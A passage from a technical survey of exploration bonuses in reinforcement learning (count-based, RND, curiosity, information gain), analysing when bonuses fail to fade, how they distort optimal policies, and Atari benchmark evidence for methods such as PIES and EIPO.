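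Other tabular results also have linear counterparts. *Logarithmic Regret for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) proves that the regret of LSVI-UCB grows only logarithmically with time when the best action in each state beats the others by at least some fixed gap. *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) analyses a version of LSVI-UCB that keeps the initial optimism. Its bonus is at least H for every state and action before the agent has any data, so every estimate starts at the maximum.

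The assumption of linearity is a strong one. Jin and colleagues therefore also consider tasks that are only within ζ of linear, meaning that the rewards and the next-state probabilities each differ from those of a linear task by at most ζ. The bound on the regret becomes

$$\sqrt{d^3H^3T}+\zeta dHT$$

up to logarithms. The second term grows linearly with time, so the bound allows a loss of ζdH per step forever. With d and H both 10 and ζ at 0.001, that is 0.1 per step, where the largest possible reward is 1. At ζ = 0.01 it is 1 per step, and the bound is empty.

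In the algorithm, β in episode k also gains a term of order ζH√(kd) to cover the error in the model. If the agent explores a direction in a fixed share f of episodes, that direction's effective count grows like fk, so the k cancels and a bonus of order ζH√(d/f) remains however long the agent trains.

These are worst cases. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation Under Adaptivity Constraints* (2021) tested two variants of LSVI-UCB that update their policies less often, on a small artificial task with an error ζ between 0.05 and 0.4, far above the level at which the bound stops guaranteeing anything. Both variants still performed reasonably well.

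### Counting with coin flips

Lobel and colleagues estimate counts without a density model. Each time the agent visits a state, it flips d coins and records the results as a list of +1s and −1s. A network then learns to predict the list from the state. Because the flips are random, its best prediction for each coin is the average over all visits to that state. After one visit, each average is +1 or −1, so its square is 1. After two visits, it is 0 half the time and ±1 otherwise, so its square is ½ on average. After n visits, the expected square is 1/n, and averaging the squares over the d coins gives a more reliable estimate. The square root of this estimate is the count-based bonus.

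The coin-flip method works with any network and any training procedure, including batches. If we replace the network with a linear model fitted by least squares, the coin flips from different visits cancel on average, and the expected square of the model's output equals φᵀΛ⁻¹φ, without the identity matrix in Λ. The coin-flip bonus is therefore a neural version of the bonus in LSVI-UCB, except that its features need not match those of the value network.

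The estimate of 1/n is exact only if the network has fitted its data perfectly, but the agent trains it for one step per move. Lobel and colleagues also found that the bonus tends to be close to 0 for a state very different from those in the training data, so it vanishes prematurely here too. To correct this, they add the output of a fixed random network, scaled so that such a state starts with a pseudo-count of about 1. In visual versions of two small test problems, their method recovered the true counts, which earlier pseudo-count methods could not do.

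Recent work has mostly adopted this estimator without adding to its theory. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) uses coin flips on the grounds that density models are impractical for language models, and *Count Counts* (2025) uses coin flips to reward unfamiliar reasoning steps. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes the 1/n relation as holding in an "idealized solution". *SUN* (2026) returns to something closer to a real count by counting the stored observations within a fixed distance of the new one. That estimate cannot drift as a network's can, but it depends on a distance the designer must choose.

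A bonus can also leave the final policy unchanged because it has no effect. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) studies training language models on human preferences with a penalty that keeps the policy close to a reference model. It proves that an earlier bonus, meant to make the learned reward optimistic, yields the same set of final policies as training without it.

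### How far the proofs reach

*MADE* (Zhang, Rashidinejad and colleagues, 2021) called it an open question how to compute confidence bounds efficiently for nonlinear models. The paper proves that its method converges to the best policy for its combined objective, assuming a near-perfect planner and accurate estimates of how often each policy visits each state. These assumptions are the most likely to fail with a neural network.

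Five years later, *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White, 2026) still describes the theory of optimistic values as limited to linear models. This is slightly too narrow, because Jin and colleagues mention an algorithm, Olive, that needs few samples in a broader class of problems. However, Olive takes too much computation to be practical in general and has no regret bound of order √T.

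Wahab and colleagues' own method avoids several of the failures above. The agent trains a group of extra value networks, each on an artificial reward chosen so that the correct values are those of a known random network. It uses the largest error in the group as the bonus, which it adds to the value estimates only when choosing an action. The main network never trains on the bonus, so no old bonus can remain in it. Wahab and colleagues also show that if the group and scale are large enough, untried actions have a high probability of starting with optimistic values.

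The bonus then fades only if the extra networks learn their targets. Each target comes from the same class of networks, so a perfect fit exists, but training may get stuck or diverge. Proofs of convergence exist for linear models and for some very wide networks that learn from data gathered by the policy they are evaluating. The agent here learns about one policy while following a more optimistic one, and Wahab and colleagues know of no proof that a neural network reaches the right values in that case.

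## Which curiosity bonuses fail to fade, and what do they make the agent do?

Prediction-error bonuses don't use counts, but they behave much like bonuses that do, because the predictor's errors are usually large in unfamiliar places and shrink as the agent gathers data there. However, part of the error may never go away, which leaves the agent with an unintended persistent bonus.

The table sorts these "curiosity" bonuses, and two alternatives to them, by what is left after unlimited experience.

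| Bonus | What is left |
|---|---|
| Error in predicting the next observation | The randomness of the observation |
| Curiosity module | The randomness that its learned features pick up |
| Random network distillation (RND) | Nothing in principle, but in practice whatever the predictor has failed to learn |
| Information gain | Nothing, if the agent's model can represent the world and its data are informative |
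| Counts or memories that reset every episode | The whole bonus, at the start of each episode |

### Predicting features instead of pixels

The most direct method is to predict the next camera image from the current image and the agent's action. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, illustrate the trouble with an agent that watches leaves moving in a breeze. It can't predict where every leaf will be, so it stays curious about the leaves forever, although they make no difference to it. Their curiosity module therefore predicts learned features of the image:

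1. A network φ turns each observation into a list of numbers, its features.
2. An inverse model looks at the features before and after a step and guesses which action the agent took. Training it also trains φ.
3. A forward model takes the features before the step, together with the action, and predicts the features after it.
4. The bonus is the forward model's squared error, multiplied by a scaling factor η/2:

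$$b=\frac{\eta}{2}\,\big\lVert\hat\varphi(s')-\varphi(s')\big\rVert^2$$

The leaves don't help the inverse model predict the action, so training doesn't push φ to represent them. Pathak and colleagues tested this by replacing 40% of the agent's view with white noise in a nine-room 3D maze, where the agent received a reward of 1 for finding a vest 270 steps away. The agent with the curiosity module still got a perfect score, while an agent that predicted pixels struggled, although it had solved the same maze without the noise.

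RND doesn't predict the future at all. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, start with a target network f whose weights are random and never change. It turns each observation x into a list of numbers. A second network, f̂, trains on the observations the agent collects and learns to produce the same numbers. The bonus is

$$b=\big\lVert\hat f(x)-f(x)\big\rVert^2$$

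An experiment tested whether this error measures novelty by training predictors on images of handwritten zeros mixed with varying numbers of images of another digit. Predictors that had seen more examples of the other digit had smaller errors on new images of it.

### What more data cannot remove

Burda and colleagues give four causes of prediction error. The predictor may have seen too few similar examples, the outcome may be random, the predictor may lack the information or capacity to predict it, or training may have failed to find the best predictor. Only the shortage of examples makes the error useful as an exploration bonus, and it is the only cause that more data reliably removes.

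Suppose the agent predicts a fair coin that shows 0 or 1, using the average of the n tosses it has seen. Its expected squared error is

$$\frac14+\frac{1}{4n}$$

The error after n tosses is 1/4 + 1/(4n), so it falls from 0.5 after one toss to 0.2525 after a hundred, but never below 0.25. The 1/(4n) term shrinks as the agent learns about the coin, while the 1/4 remains because the tosses are random. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.25β at every step adds up to 25β, so by the general loss bound the agent can lose up to 25β of task value.

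With RND, the bonus for the coin can fall to zero, because the target network's outputs for "heads" and "tails" are fixed and the predictor can learn both. This removes randomness as a source of error. The designer can also remove lack of capacity as a source by giving the predictor the same architecture as the target, which guarantees that a perfect predictor exists. Training can still fail to find it.

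### The television in the maze

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested what happens when randomness still contributes to the bonus. They placed the agent in a 3D maze of nine rooms, in the room furthest from the goal, and gave it a reward of 1 only at the goal. The agent never found the goal without a bonus, but it typically learned to reach it every time when it also received a bonus for errors in predicting the next observation's features.

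They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. This slowed learning drastically, whether the features came from an inverse model or from a fixed random network. But in some long runs, the agent eventually reached the goal consistently, so at least part of the damage was to what it achieved in a limited time, which is question (c). The experiment doesn't settle question (a), because it doesn't show which policy was best for the combined reward.

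The inverse model handled white noise that the agent could not control, but here the agent can change the channel with a remote control. To identify that action, the inverse model needs features that represent the screen, so the forward model has to predict a random picture. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the general problem to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991, soon after he had proposed prediction error as a reward.

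Burda and colleagues added the television because they had not seen the effect in their experiments on video games. In the RND paper, however, it appeared without a television in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a maze of deadly rooms for rare rewards. The experimenters used "sticky actions", meaning that the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. They compared RND with an otherwise identical agent whose network predicted the features of the next observation. By the end of training, that agent was moving back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, it could not predict whether one more step would take it into the next room, where the whole picture is different, so a little randomness in its movements produced a large prediction error.

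### Static and skulls

RND can also reward noise, because each frame of static is a new observation. *Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) shows this with the Random Disco Maze. Every episode has a new maze of 21 by 21 squares, and at every step each piece of wall takes one of five colours at random. Ten pieces of wall can be coloured in almost ten million ways. There is no task reward, and walking into a wall ends the episode. The RND agent learned to avoid the walls but not to explore, because stepping back and forth between two squares was enough to produce new images.

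*Beyond Surprise* (2023) reports a similar result in a 3D maze where the agent carries the television with it and can watch it at any time. RND gave its highest bonus for watching the television, and the RND agent did not outperform an agent with no bonus.

RND removes randomness from the prediction target, which is a fixed function of the observation, but the observations themselves can still be random. A predictor that matched the target on every possible image would give no bonus for static, but also none for undiscovered rooms. RND detects novelty only because training on familiar images leaves the error high on unfamiliar ones. If the noise has only a few possible values, like the coin, the agent soon becomes familiar with all of them.

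The attraction to noise doesn't always lower task success by much. In one test from *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an RND agent spent two to four times as much of each episode in a room with random observations as an agent trained with SGCRL, a goal-reaching method. Yet the noise reduced the RND agent's success rate by about 11%, compared with about 8% for the SGCRL agent.

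In *Montezuma's Revenge*, RND agents that had collected all the rewards they knew how to get reliably often stayed near dangerous objects. They jumped back and forth over a moving skull, stood between laser gates, and got on and off bridges that disappear. Burda and colleagues suggest that such situations are hard to reach and so stay rare in the agent's experience, which keeps the predictor's error high. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues suspect that this behavior is especially harmful in *Pitfall!*, another Atari game, where every room is full of dangers.

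The way the agent adds up its bonuses may make this worse. Its task return stops at "game over", but its bonus return continues into the next game. Burda and colleagues chose this so that the risk of dying would not deter the agent from attempting a difficult jump that might lead to a secret room. However, an agent that dies then loses only the task reward it still expected to collect and some time replaying familiar rooms, so it has little reason to avoid dying once it has collected every reward it knows about. One advantage of the choice is that a constant bonus no longer gives the agent a reason to avoid finishing, because the bonus continues after the episode ends.

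Rescaling can also stop a bonus from fading. To keep the bonus at a consistent size, Burda and colleagues divide it by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the bonus returns. They describe the bonus as disappearing over time, but this division slows that down. How much it does so depends on the period the estimate covers, assuming that the spread of the returns at any time is proportional to the prediction errors. If the estimate covers only recent training, a uniform fall in the errors cancels out and the rescaled bonus doesn't shrink. If it covers all of training, errors that fall like 1/t give a rescaled bonus that falls like 1/√t, and errors that fall like 1/t^¼ give one that levels off at a constant. The designer therefore can't tell from the raw error alone whether the bonus will fade.

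### Paying for information

An agent can avoid the coin's appeal by rewarding itself for what it learns from an observation instead of how badly it predicted it. In the analysis by Caron and colleagues, the next state is

$$s'=f(s,a)+\varepsilon$$

where f is an unknown function and ε is normally distributed noise with variance σ². The agent starts with a prior over the unknowns, θ = (f, σ²), and updates it by Bayes' rule to get a posterior. The bonus for a transition is its information gain, the amount by which it reduces the entropy of the posterior:

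$$b=H\big[p(\theta\mid D)\big]-H\big[p(\theta\mid D,s,a,s')\big]$$

Here D is the data the agent already has. Caron and colleagues prove that if the posterior concentrates on the true θ as the number of transitions grows, the information gain converges to zero in probability. The value of a policy under the combined reward therefore converges to its value for the task.

The posterior concentrates under two assumptions. The prior must give positive probability to models arbitrarily close to the true one, so the theorem doesn't cover a model class too simple to approximate the true model. Statistical tests must also exist that can tell the true model from models not close to it, with error probabilities that shrink exponentially as data accumulate. An agent that stops visiting part of the world may not collect the data needed for such tests.

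The proof in the appendix has a gap. It ends by subtracting the entropy of a point mass from itself and taking the result to be zero, but for continuous parameters like these the entropy of a point mass is minus infinity, so the difference is undefined. A direct argument gives the same conclusion for the expected information gain when σ² is known. Let v be the variance of the agent's remaining uncertainty about f(s, a). The agent's forecast of the next state then has variance v + σ², of which σ² is pure noise. Since a normal distribution has the highest entropy for a given variance,

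$$\mathbb{E}[b]\;\le\;\tfrac12\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{v}{\sigma^2}\Big)$$

The right side goes to zero as v does, however noisy the world is. More noise makes the bound smaller, because a noisier observation gives less information about f.

Suppose σ² is 1 and the agent starts with no useful prior knowledge and learns about one state-action pair only by trying it. After n tries, v is 1/n, and the bound holds with equality.

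| Tries | Expected squared prediction error | Expected information gain | 1/√n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.048 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 0.0050 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 1.001 | 0.00050 | 0.032 |

The information gain shrinks like 1/(2n), much faster than the agent's sampling error, which shrinks like 1/√n. With a constant β, a bonus that shrinks this fast can leave the agent choosing the wrong action forever, as in Kolter and Ng's two-armed bandit. Caron and colleagues' theorem gives a good answer to question (a) in the limit, but it doesn't answer question (b).

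The bonus can also take very long to fade when the agent has to learn a function over a large space. For one standard type of prior, called a Gaussian process, Caron and colleagues give a rate of

$$n^{-1/(2+d/\alpha)}$$

where n now counts all transitions, d is the number of input dimensions and α measures how smooth f is. With α = 2, reducing this by a factor of ten takes a thousand times as much data in two dimensions and ten million times as much in ten. They note that these rates are for data collected at random and that an agent that chooses its data may do better.

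Finding an exact posterior for a neural network usually takes too much computation, so the agent can train several networks and use their disagreement to estimate the expected information gain. If every network gives a coin a 50% chance of heads, they agree and the bonus is zero. If one of two networks predicts a 90% chance and the other predicts 10%, the bonus is 0.53 bits.

Caron and colleagues tested this estimate on a noisy version of Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car has to get out of a valley. The noise was stronger at high speeds and near the bottom of the valley. While the car acted at random and the networks trained on the results, the disagreement fell towards zero, but the prediction error and the entropy of the forecasts levelled off well above zero. The entropy stayed higher when the noise varied from place to place than when it was uniform.

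### Bonuses that start again in every episode

Some designers want the bonus to persist. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues argue that when a bonus fades, the agent loses its reason to return to a familiar place, even if that place leads to unexplored ones. If the bonus fades before the agent has learned enough, the agent also goes back to acting more or less at random.

The Never Give Up agent therefore has a memory that it empties at the start of each episode. At each step, it compares the features of its current observation with those in memory. It learns these features with an inverse model like the one in the curiosity module. From the most similar entries, it estimates n, the number of times it has seen a similar observation in the episode, and the bonus is about 1/√n. The agent gets as large a bonus for a room it visited thousands of times in earlier episodes as for a completely new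 one, provided it has not been there in this episode.

The agent multiplies this bonus by a factor between 1 and 5 based on its RND error. The factor shrinks as the agent becomes familiar with a place over many episodes, but it never falls below 1, so the bonus for the current episode remains.

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues acknowledge that a policy trained on this bonus will always be partly driven by it. They therefore train up to 32 policies in one network, with bonus weights from 0 to 0.3, and use the policy with weight 0 for the task. Its reward contains no bonus, so only question (b) remains. They warn that sharing a network may work poorly in games where the best way to explore is almost the opposite of the best way to score.

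### When it pays to wait

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) analyzes how a bonus of this kind can affect the best policy. The agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small grid, for a reward of 1 at the goal. The bonus is β/n on the n-th visit to a tile, and the counts reset every episode.

Suppose the agent is one step from the goal and has visited its current tile n times, including now. It can go straight to the goal, or it can first wait for t steps, for example by turning left and right on the spot. Waiting reduces the value of the goal from 1 to γ^t, but the agent collects a bonus at each step. Waiting is better if

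$$1-\gamma^t\;<\;\sum_{k=0}^{t-1}\gamma^k\,\frac{\beta}{n+k+1}$$

The cost on the left can also be written as a sum, with a term (1 − γ)γ^k for each step. Comparing the two sums term by term shows that a further step of waiting pays exactly when the next bonus is larger than 1 − γ. The bonuses keep getting smaller, so if the first step doesn't pay, no longer wait does either. The condition for waiting at all is therefore

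$$\frac{\beta}{n+1}\;>\;1-\gamma$$

The table applies it to the three settings Forbes and colleagues tested, for an agent visiting a tile next to the goal for the first time.

| β | γ | Cost of the first wait | Bonus for the first wait | Steps worth waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 2 |
| 0.025 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 3 |

The discount factor matters as much as the weight. Designers often raise γ to make an agent plan further ahead, but this also reduces how much return the agent loses by delaying. At γ = 0.999, the first wait would reduce the return by only 0.001, so even the smallest weight in the table would make waiting worthwhile.

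Further from the goal, waiting one step reduces the agent's return by 1 − γ times everything it still stands to collect, including bonuses along the way. With thirty new tiles still to cross at β = 0.02 and γ = 0.995, the loss is about 0.0071. The bonus for the first wait still exceeds this loss, but the bonus for the next is only 0.0067, so waiting again would lower the return.

An agent that delays finishing earns more by visiting new tiles than by waiting. Next to the goal, stepping onto a new tile and back earns about 0.03 at β = 0.02 and loses about 0.01. The best policy for the combined reward therefore tours the grid before it finishes, and it does so in every episode because the counts reset. If the counts lasted for the agent's whole life, the detours would eventually earn less than they lose, as happened with the side chamber in the maze. In the experiments, agents with the two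 larger weights did take longer to reach the goal than agents with a corrected version of the bonus.

A bonus of β/√n leads to much longer delays, because it shrinks more slowly during the episode. Never Give Up's most exploratory policy uses β = 0.3 and γ = 0.99. With those settings, an agent that counted exactly would gain by waiting next to a goal worth 1 until n reached 900.

### When the bonus fails at exploration too

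A bonus that leaves the agent with a worse policy for the task can also fail to make it explore well. In the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, one room is behind two locked doors. The level has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once. To reach the room, the agent has to leave two easier doors closed, although opening them gives an immediate reward. Burda and colleagues found that the RND bonus was too small to make saving the keys worthwhile, so their agents rarely got into the room.

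Viteri and colleagues construct a case in which even an agent that maximises its bonus perfectly explores badly. A machine has an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. The agent's first action permanently selects one of two modes, and the agent can observe the alarm in both. In inspection mode, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, but the machine's display then stays off. In play mode, it doesn't learn this, but the display keeps responding to its actions with partly random digits and colours. The agent knows the probabilities from the start, so it can learn nothing from the display.

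Inspection is the better way to explore because an agent that has inspected knows the probabilities and can use them to generate its own display outputs, reproducing everything an agent in play mode would have seen. An agent that skipped inspection cannot work out what inspection would have shown. If it has heard nothing so far, it cannot tell whether the alarm is late or will never ring.

A count-based bonus of 1/√n still favours play, even though it fades with experience. After inspection, almost every observation is the same one of four possible kinds, so the bonuses add up to about 200 over 10,000 steps. In play mode, the agent can spread its observations over several kinds and collect more than 330. Viteri and colleagues prove that for any horizon of at least 64 steps, every policy that maximises this bonus skips inspection.

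In this same environment, surprise-based bonuses make the agent keep the display of random digits running. With the prior that Viteri and colleagues use, the first observation carries two bits of surprise in either mode. After that, the display in play mode supplies one more bit every second step, forever. At γ = 0.99, these later bits have a discounted total of about 50, compared with one bit for the one useful answer.

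With some information-gain bonuses, too, a policy can maximise the bonus and still explore less well than it could. But Viteri and colleagues prove that total information gain, without discounting, is always higher for the better of two ways to explore when there are finitely many possible worlds and the prior gives each a positive probability. The proof doesn't cover the alarm environment, which has infinitely many possible worlds, one for each possible delay and one in which the alarm never rings.

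## How much task score do bonuses cost in practice, and does turning them down recover it?

Over a broad set of tasks, a curiosity bonus lowers the score about as often as it raises it. Most of the evidence comes from Atari, where bonuses help a great deal in a few games with rare rewards. *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) reported that prediction-error bonuses, tested on 14 games, lowered the score in Q\*bert. The predictor could not adapt to a sudden change in the game, so almost every state earned about the same bonus.

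### Sixty games with one agent

Studies of new bonuses often also changed the learning algorithm and the length of training, which made it hard to tell what had raised the score. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) kept both fixed and found that bonuses typically lowered scores in easier games, but it tested only a handful of those. *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to 60 games. The experiments date from 2019 and 2020, so the scores are useful for comparing rewards but of little use for judging what agents can do today.

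Four versions of the same agent, Rainbow, each used a different bonus: RND, the curiosity module, or pseudo-counts from one of two density models. A fifth version had no bonus and explored only by taking a random action 1% of the time. The four bonus agents also took random actions at that rate after the first million frames. A sixth, NoisyNets, explored by adding noise to its network's weights. Each agent trained for 200 million frames, and the bonuses were tuned on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

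In that game, the agent without a bonus scored 780, while RND and the two pseudo-counts scored between 4,650 and 5,200. In the six other games with sparse rewards and hard exploration, the bonuses made no visible difference except in *Gravitar*, where the agent without a bonus scored 1,999 and none of the others reached 1,450.

In the published results, RND scored higher than the agent without a bonus in 25 of the 60 games, lower in 34 and the same in one. Many of these differences are too small to mean much. Ali Taïga and colleagues conclude that bonuses raise scores in a few games and lower them by about as much in others. Only NoisyNets, which trains on the task reward alone, improved scores with any consistency.

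A bonus weight that suits *Montezuma's Revenge* could be too high for other games, so RND and one of the pseudo-counts were tuned again on five of them. The new search gave the same β for RND, and the overall result did not change.

### Sixty-one games with another agent

Chen and colleagues ran a similar comparison with PPO, a standard algorithm that changes the policy only a little at each update. They trained it on 61 games, with at least five runs per game, and measured the chance that a randomly chosen run with RND beats a randomly chosen run without it in the same game. That chance was 0.49, with a 95% interval from 0.46 to 0.52, so adding RND was about as likely to lower the score as to raise it.

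The table gives mean scores from the two studies for some of the games where RND made a large difference to at least one agent.

| Game | Rainbow, no bonus | Rainbow with RND | PPO, no bonus | PPO with RND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 780 | 5,199 | 0.2 | 2,280 |
| *Venture* | 1,592 | 1,555 | 102 | 1,150 |
| *James Bond* | 722 | 840 | 13,416 | 3,972 |
| *Chopper Command* | 12,578 | 2,675 | 8,225 | 9,466 |
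| *Elevator Action* | 75,946 | 76,118 | 45,704 | 9,778 |

RND reduced PPO's score by 70% in *James Bond* but slightly improved Rainbow's. In *Chopper Command*, it helped PPO and hurt Rainbow. *Venture* is a hard exploration game for PPO, but Rainbow does well in it without a bonus. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow may need bonuses less because it replays important transitions more often, so it can learn from a rare success without repeating it.

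The two studies also scaled the bonus differently and trained for different lengths of time, so the algorithm may not explain every reversal. But whether the task score drops in one of these games clearly depends on more than the game and the bonus.

### Slow learning or a changed optimum?

We can answer question (c) from a lower score at the end of training, but we can't tell from that score whether the bonus changed the best policy or only slowed the agent's learning.

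Many of the Rainbow agents were still improving when training stopped. In *Asterix*, for example, the agent without a bonus scored 9,279 after 100 million frames and 17,337 after 200 million. Chen and colleagues instead trained until the scores with and without RND levelled off, which took about 49 million frames in most games and twice that in *Montezuma's Revenge*. A flat curve is better evidence of convergence, but it can also mean that the agent is stuck.

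In *Enduro*, a racing game, Rainbow with the curiosity module got worse as training went on, which slow learning cannot explain. It scored 1,727 after 10 million frames, 238 after 100 million and 32 after 200 million. Rainbow without a bonus stayed above 2,100 from 50 million frames on. The agent with the module may have found a policy that earned more bonus and less task reward, or its training may have become unstable. We cannot determine which from the scores alone.

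Longer training doesn't reliably recover the lost score either. Ali Taïga and colleagues extended some runs to a billion frames. Scores kept rising in the easier games, but mostly levelled off or fell in the hard exploration games, except for RND in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The researchers suggest that the bonus may have collapsed, which would leave the agent with little reason to explore.

Chen and colleagues built a small task to isolate the distraction. The agent sees only a small area around itself. A goal at the top of the map gives a task reward of 1 for every step the agent spends there. Dots appear at new random places along a bottom corridor in every episode, so RND keeps giving a bonus for them. The agent with RND earned less task reward than the agent without a bonus, though the agent without a bonus may also have missed the goal in some runs.

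The low score could mean that the bonus changed the optimum, or that the agent failed to learn the optimal policy. If the agent never finds the spot at the top, it has never compared the two rewards, and the spot could still be the better choice under the combined reward. One could test this by freezing the bonus and measuring the combined return of the policies trained with and without it. If the policy trained without the bonus also earns the higher combined return, the other policy doesn't maximise the combined reward, and its low score is at least partly a failure of learning.

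### When a larger bonus helps

Chen and colleagues also tried five values of β in each of six games, and no single value worked best in all of them. A β that made the bonus about as large as the task reward helped RND substantially in *James Bond* but hurt it in *Yars' Revenge*. In *James Bond*, usually classed as an easy exploration game, β = 50 did better than β = 0.1.

A changed optimum cannot explain why the larger weight did better, at least if the bonus is the same function in both runs. Let π₁ and π₂ maximise the combined reward at weights β₁ < β₂, with task values V₁ and V₂ and bonus totals B₁ and B₂. Each policy is at least as good as the other at its own weight:

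$$V_1+\beta_1B_1\ge V_2+\beta_1B_2,\qquad V_2+\beta_2B_2\ge V_1+\beta_2B_1$$

Adding these gives (β₂ − β₁)(B₂ − B₁) ≥ 0, so B₂ is at least B₁. The first inequality then gives

$$V_1-V_2\;\ge\;\beta_1(B_2-B_1)\;\ge\;0$$

Raising β can therefore never raise the task value of the policy that is best for the combined reward. If a higher weight leads to a higher score, the improvement must come from how well the agent learns. (RND's bonus depends on the data each agent collects, so the two runs did not have exactly the same bonus, but this is still the most natural reading.)

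Chen and colleagues found that PPO with RND often did better when they divided the task rewards by a running estimate of their spread. In *James Bond* this raised the score from 3,972 to 13,474, slightly above the score without a bonus. They estimate that the bonus and the task reward in that game are about equal in size at β = 23, so at the default of 1 the bonus had been relatively small. The 70% loss before rescaling is therefore poor evidence that an oversized bonus had made a different policy optimal.

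### Turning the weight down to zero

If β reaches zero, the combined reward becomes the task reward, so the answer to (a) is yes by construction. Suppose that in the maze with the side chamber, β starts at 0.03 and falls linearly to zero over 1,000 attempts. Once β drops below 0.0199, at about attempt 337, the best policy for the combined reward skips the detour and goes straight to the exit.

The agent still has to learn that policy. If it trained on the sum, its value estimates contain old bonuses that it must unlearn. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, avoid this with a method called Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping, or PIES. They designed it for advice, meaning extra rewards from a person or another agent, but it works the same way with a bonus. Like Morere and Ramos, they keep separate value estimates for the task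 (Q) and the extra reward (A), and combine them only when the agent chooses an action. It usually takes the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+\xi\,A(s,a)$$

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero.

In a test on a grid of four squares, an agent using PIES learned the shortest route even though a bad adviser rewarded moves away from the goal. On a larger grid and a pole-balancing task, a PIES agent with good advice learned faster than an agent with no advice.

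The best decay rate depended on the quality of the advice. Of the four values of C tried on the small grid, the smallest, 5, worked best with the bad adviser and the largest, 50, with a good one. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good therefore can't choose the right rate in advance. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the same criticism of fixed schedules, which can waste samples on bad advice and sometimes give good advice too little time.

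PIES also relies on ordinary learning once ξ reaches zero and the bonus is gone. In the original maze, an agent that has not found the exit by then goes back to choosing doors at random, with about a one-in-a-million chance of finding it on each attempt. Even an agent that has already found rewards can get worse as the bonus fades. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, when *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* reduced RND's weight to zero by halfway through training, the score dropped as the weight neared zero and never recovered.

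Across their 61 games, Chen and colleagues got better results by decaying RND's weight linearly than by keeping it constant. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, linear decay scored 2,217, close to plain RND's 2,280. The weight stops falling at a preset minimum, so the bonus disappears only if that minimum is zero.

### Making task reward a constraint

Instead of fixing a schedule, Chen and colleagues' own method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), adjusts the balance according to how much task reward the agent is losing. It starts from a constrained problem:

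$$\max_\pi\; V^\pi+\beta B^\pi\quad\text{subject to}\quad V^\pi=V^*$$

Only task-optimal policies satisfy the constraint, so in an exact solution the bonus could only break ties between them. That would be harmless, but it wouldn't help exploration, because an exact solution would require already knowing V*. Any help with exploration must come from how the algorithm approaches the solution.

The algorithm replaces the constraint with a penalty of α for each unit of lost task value, where α is at least zero. The agent then maximises

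$$V^\pi+\beta B^\pi-\alpha\,(V^*-V^\pi)$$

V* doesn't depend on the agent's policy, so this amounts to training on (1 + α)r + βb. Raising α therefore has the same effect on the best policy as lowering the bonus weight to β/(1 + α). In the earlier choice between a job and a room with a screen of static, where the best choice switches from the job to the room at β = 2, an agent with β = 4 would choose the job again at any α above 1.

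To set α without knowing V*, EIPO trains a second policy for the task and compares the two:

$$\alpha\;\leftarrow\;\alpha-\kappa\,\big(V^{\pi_{\text{mix}}}-V^{\pi_{\text{task}}}\big)$$

Here π_mix is the policy that also trains on the bonus, and the step size κ is 0.005. If π_mix earns less task reward than π_task, α rises and the bonus counts for less. One policy collects data while the other improves, and they switch roles when progress stops.

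In the corridor task, α fell for about the first half million steps, levelled off once the agent found the goal, and rose after about a million steps. The EIPO agent earned more task reward than both the plain RND agent and the agent with no bonus.

This algorithm solves the constrained problem only approximately. Most importantly, it uses π_task in place of the optimal policy. If neither of the agent's two policies has found the task reward, both score zero, and there is no measured loss to correct. The agent also estimates each policy's performance from data the other collected, which is reliable only while the two are similar. The policies share part of a network, so training one can disturb the other. One of the value estimates also leaves out α, because the network had trouble fitting a target that kept changing. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* correctly notes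 that EIPO is not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies.

EIPO still did well in the experiments. A run with EIPO beat a run on task reward alone with probability 0.65 (interval 0.62 to 0.67), and beat linear decay with probability 0.59. The first comparison may slightly favour EIPO, because EIPO used the rescaled task rewards and the agent without a bonus apparently did not.

| Game | Task reward only | RND | RND, rescaled task reward | Same, with decay | EIPO |
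|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *James Bond* | 13,416 | 3,972 | 13,474 | 12,322 | 15,352 |
| *Elevator Action* | 45,704 | 9,778 | 12,121 | 19,251 | 48,303 |
| *Battle Zone* | 83,826 | 47,128 | 72,117 | 61,939 | 87,478 |
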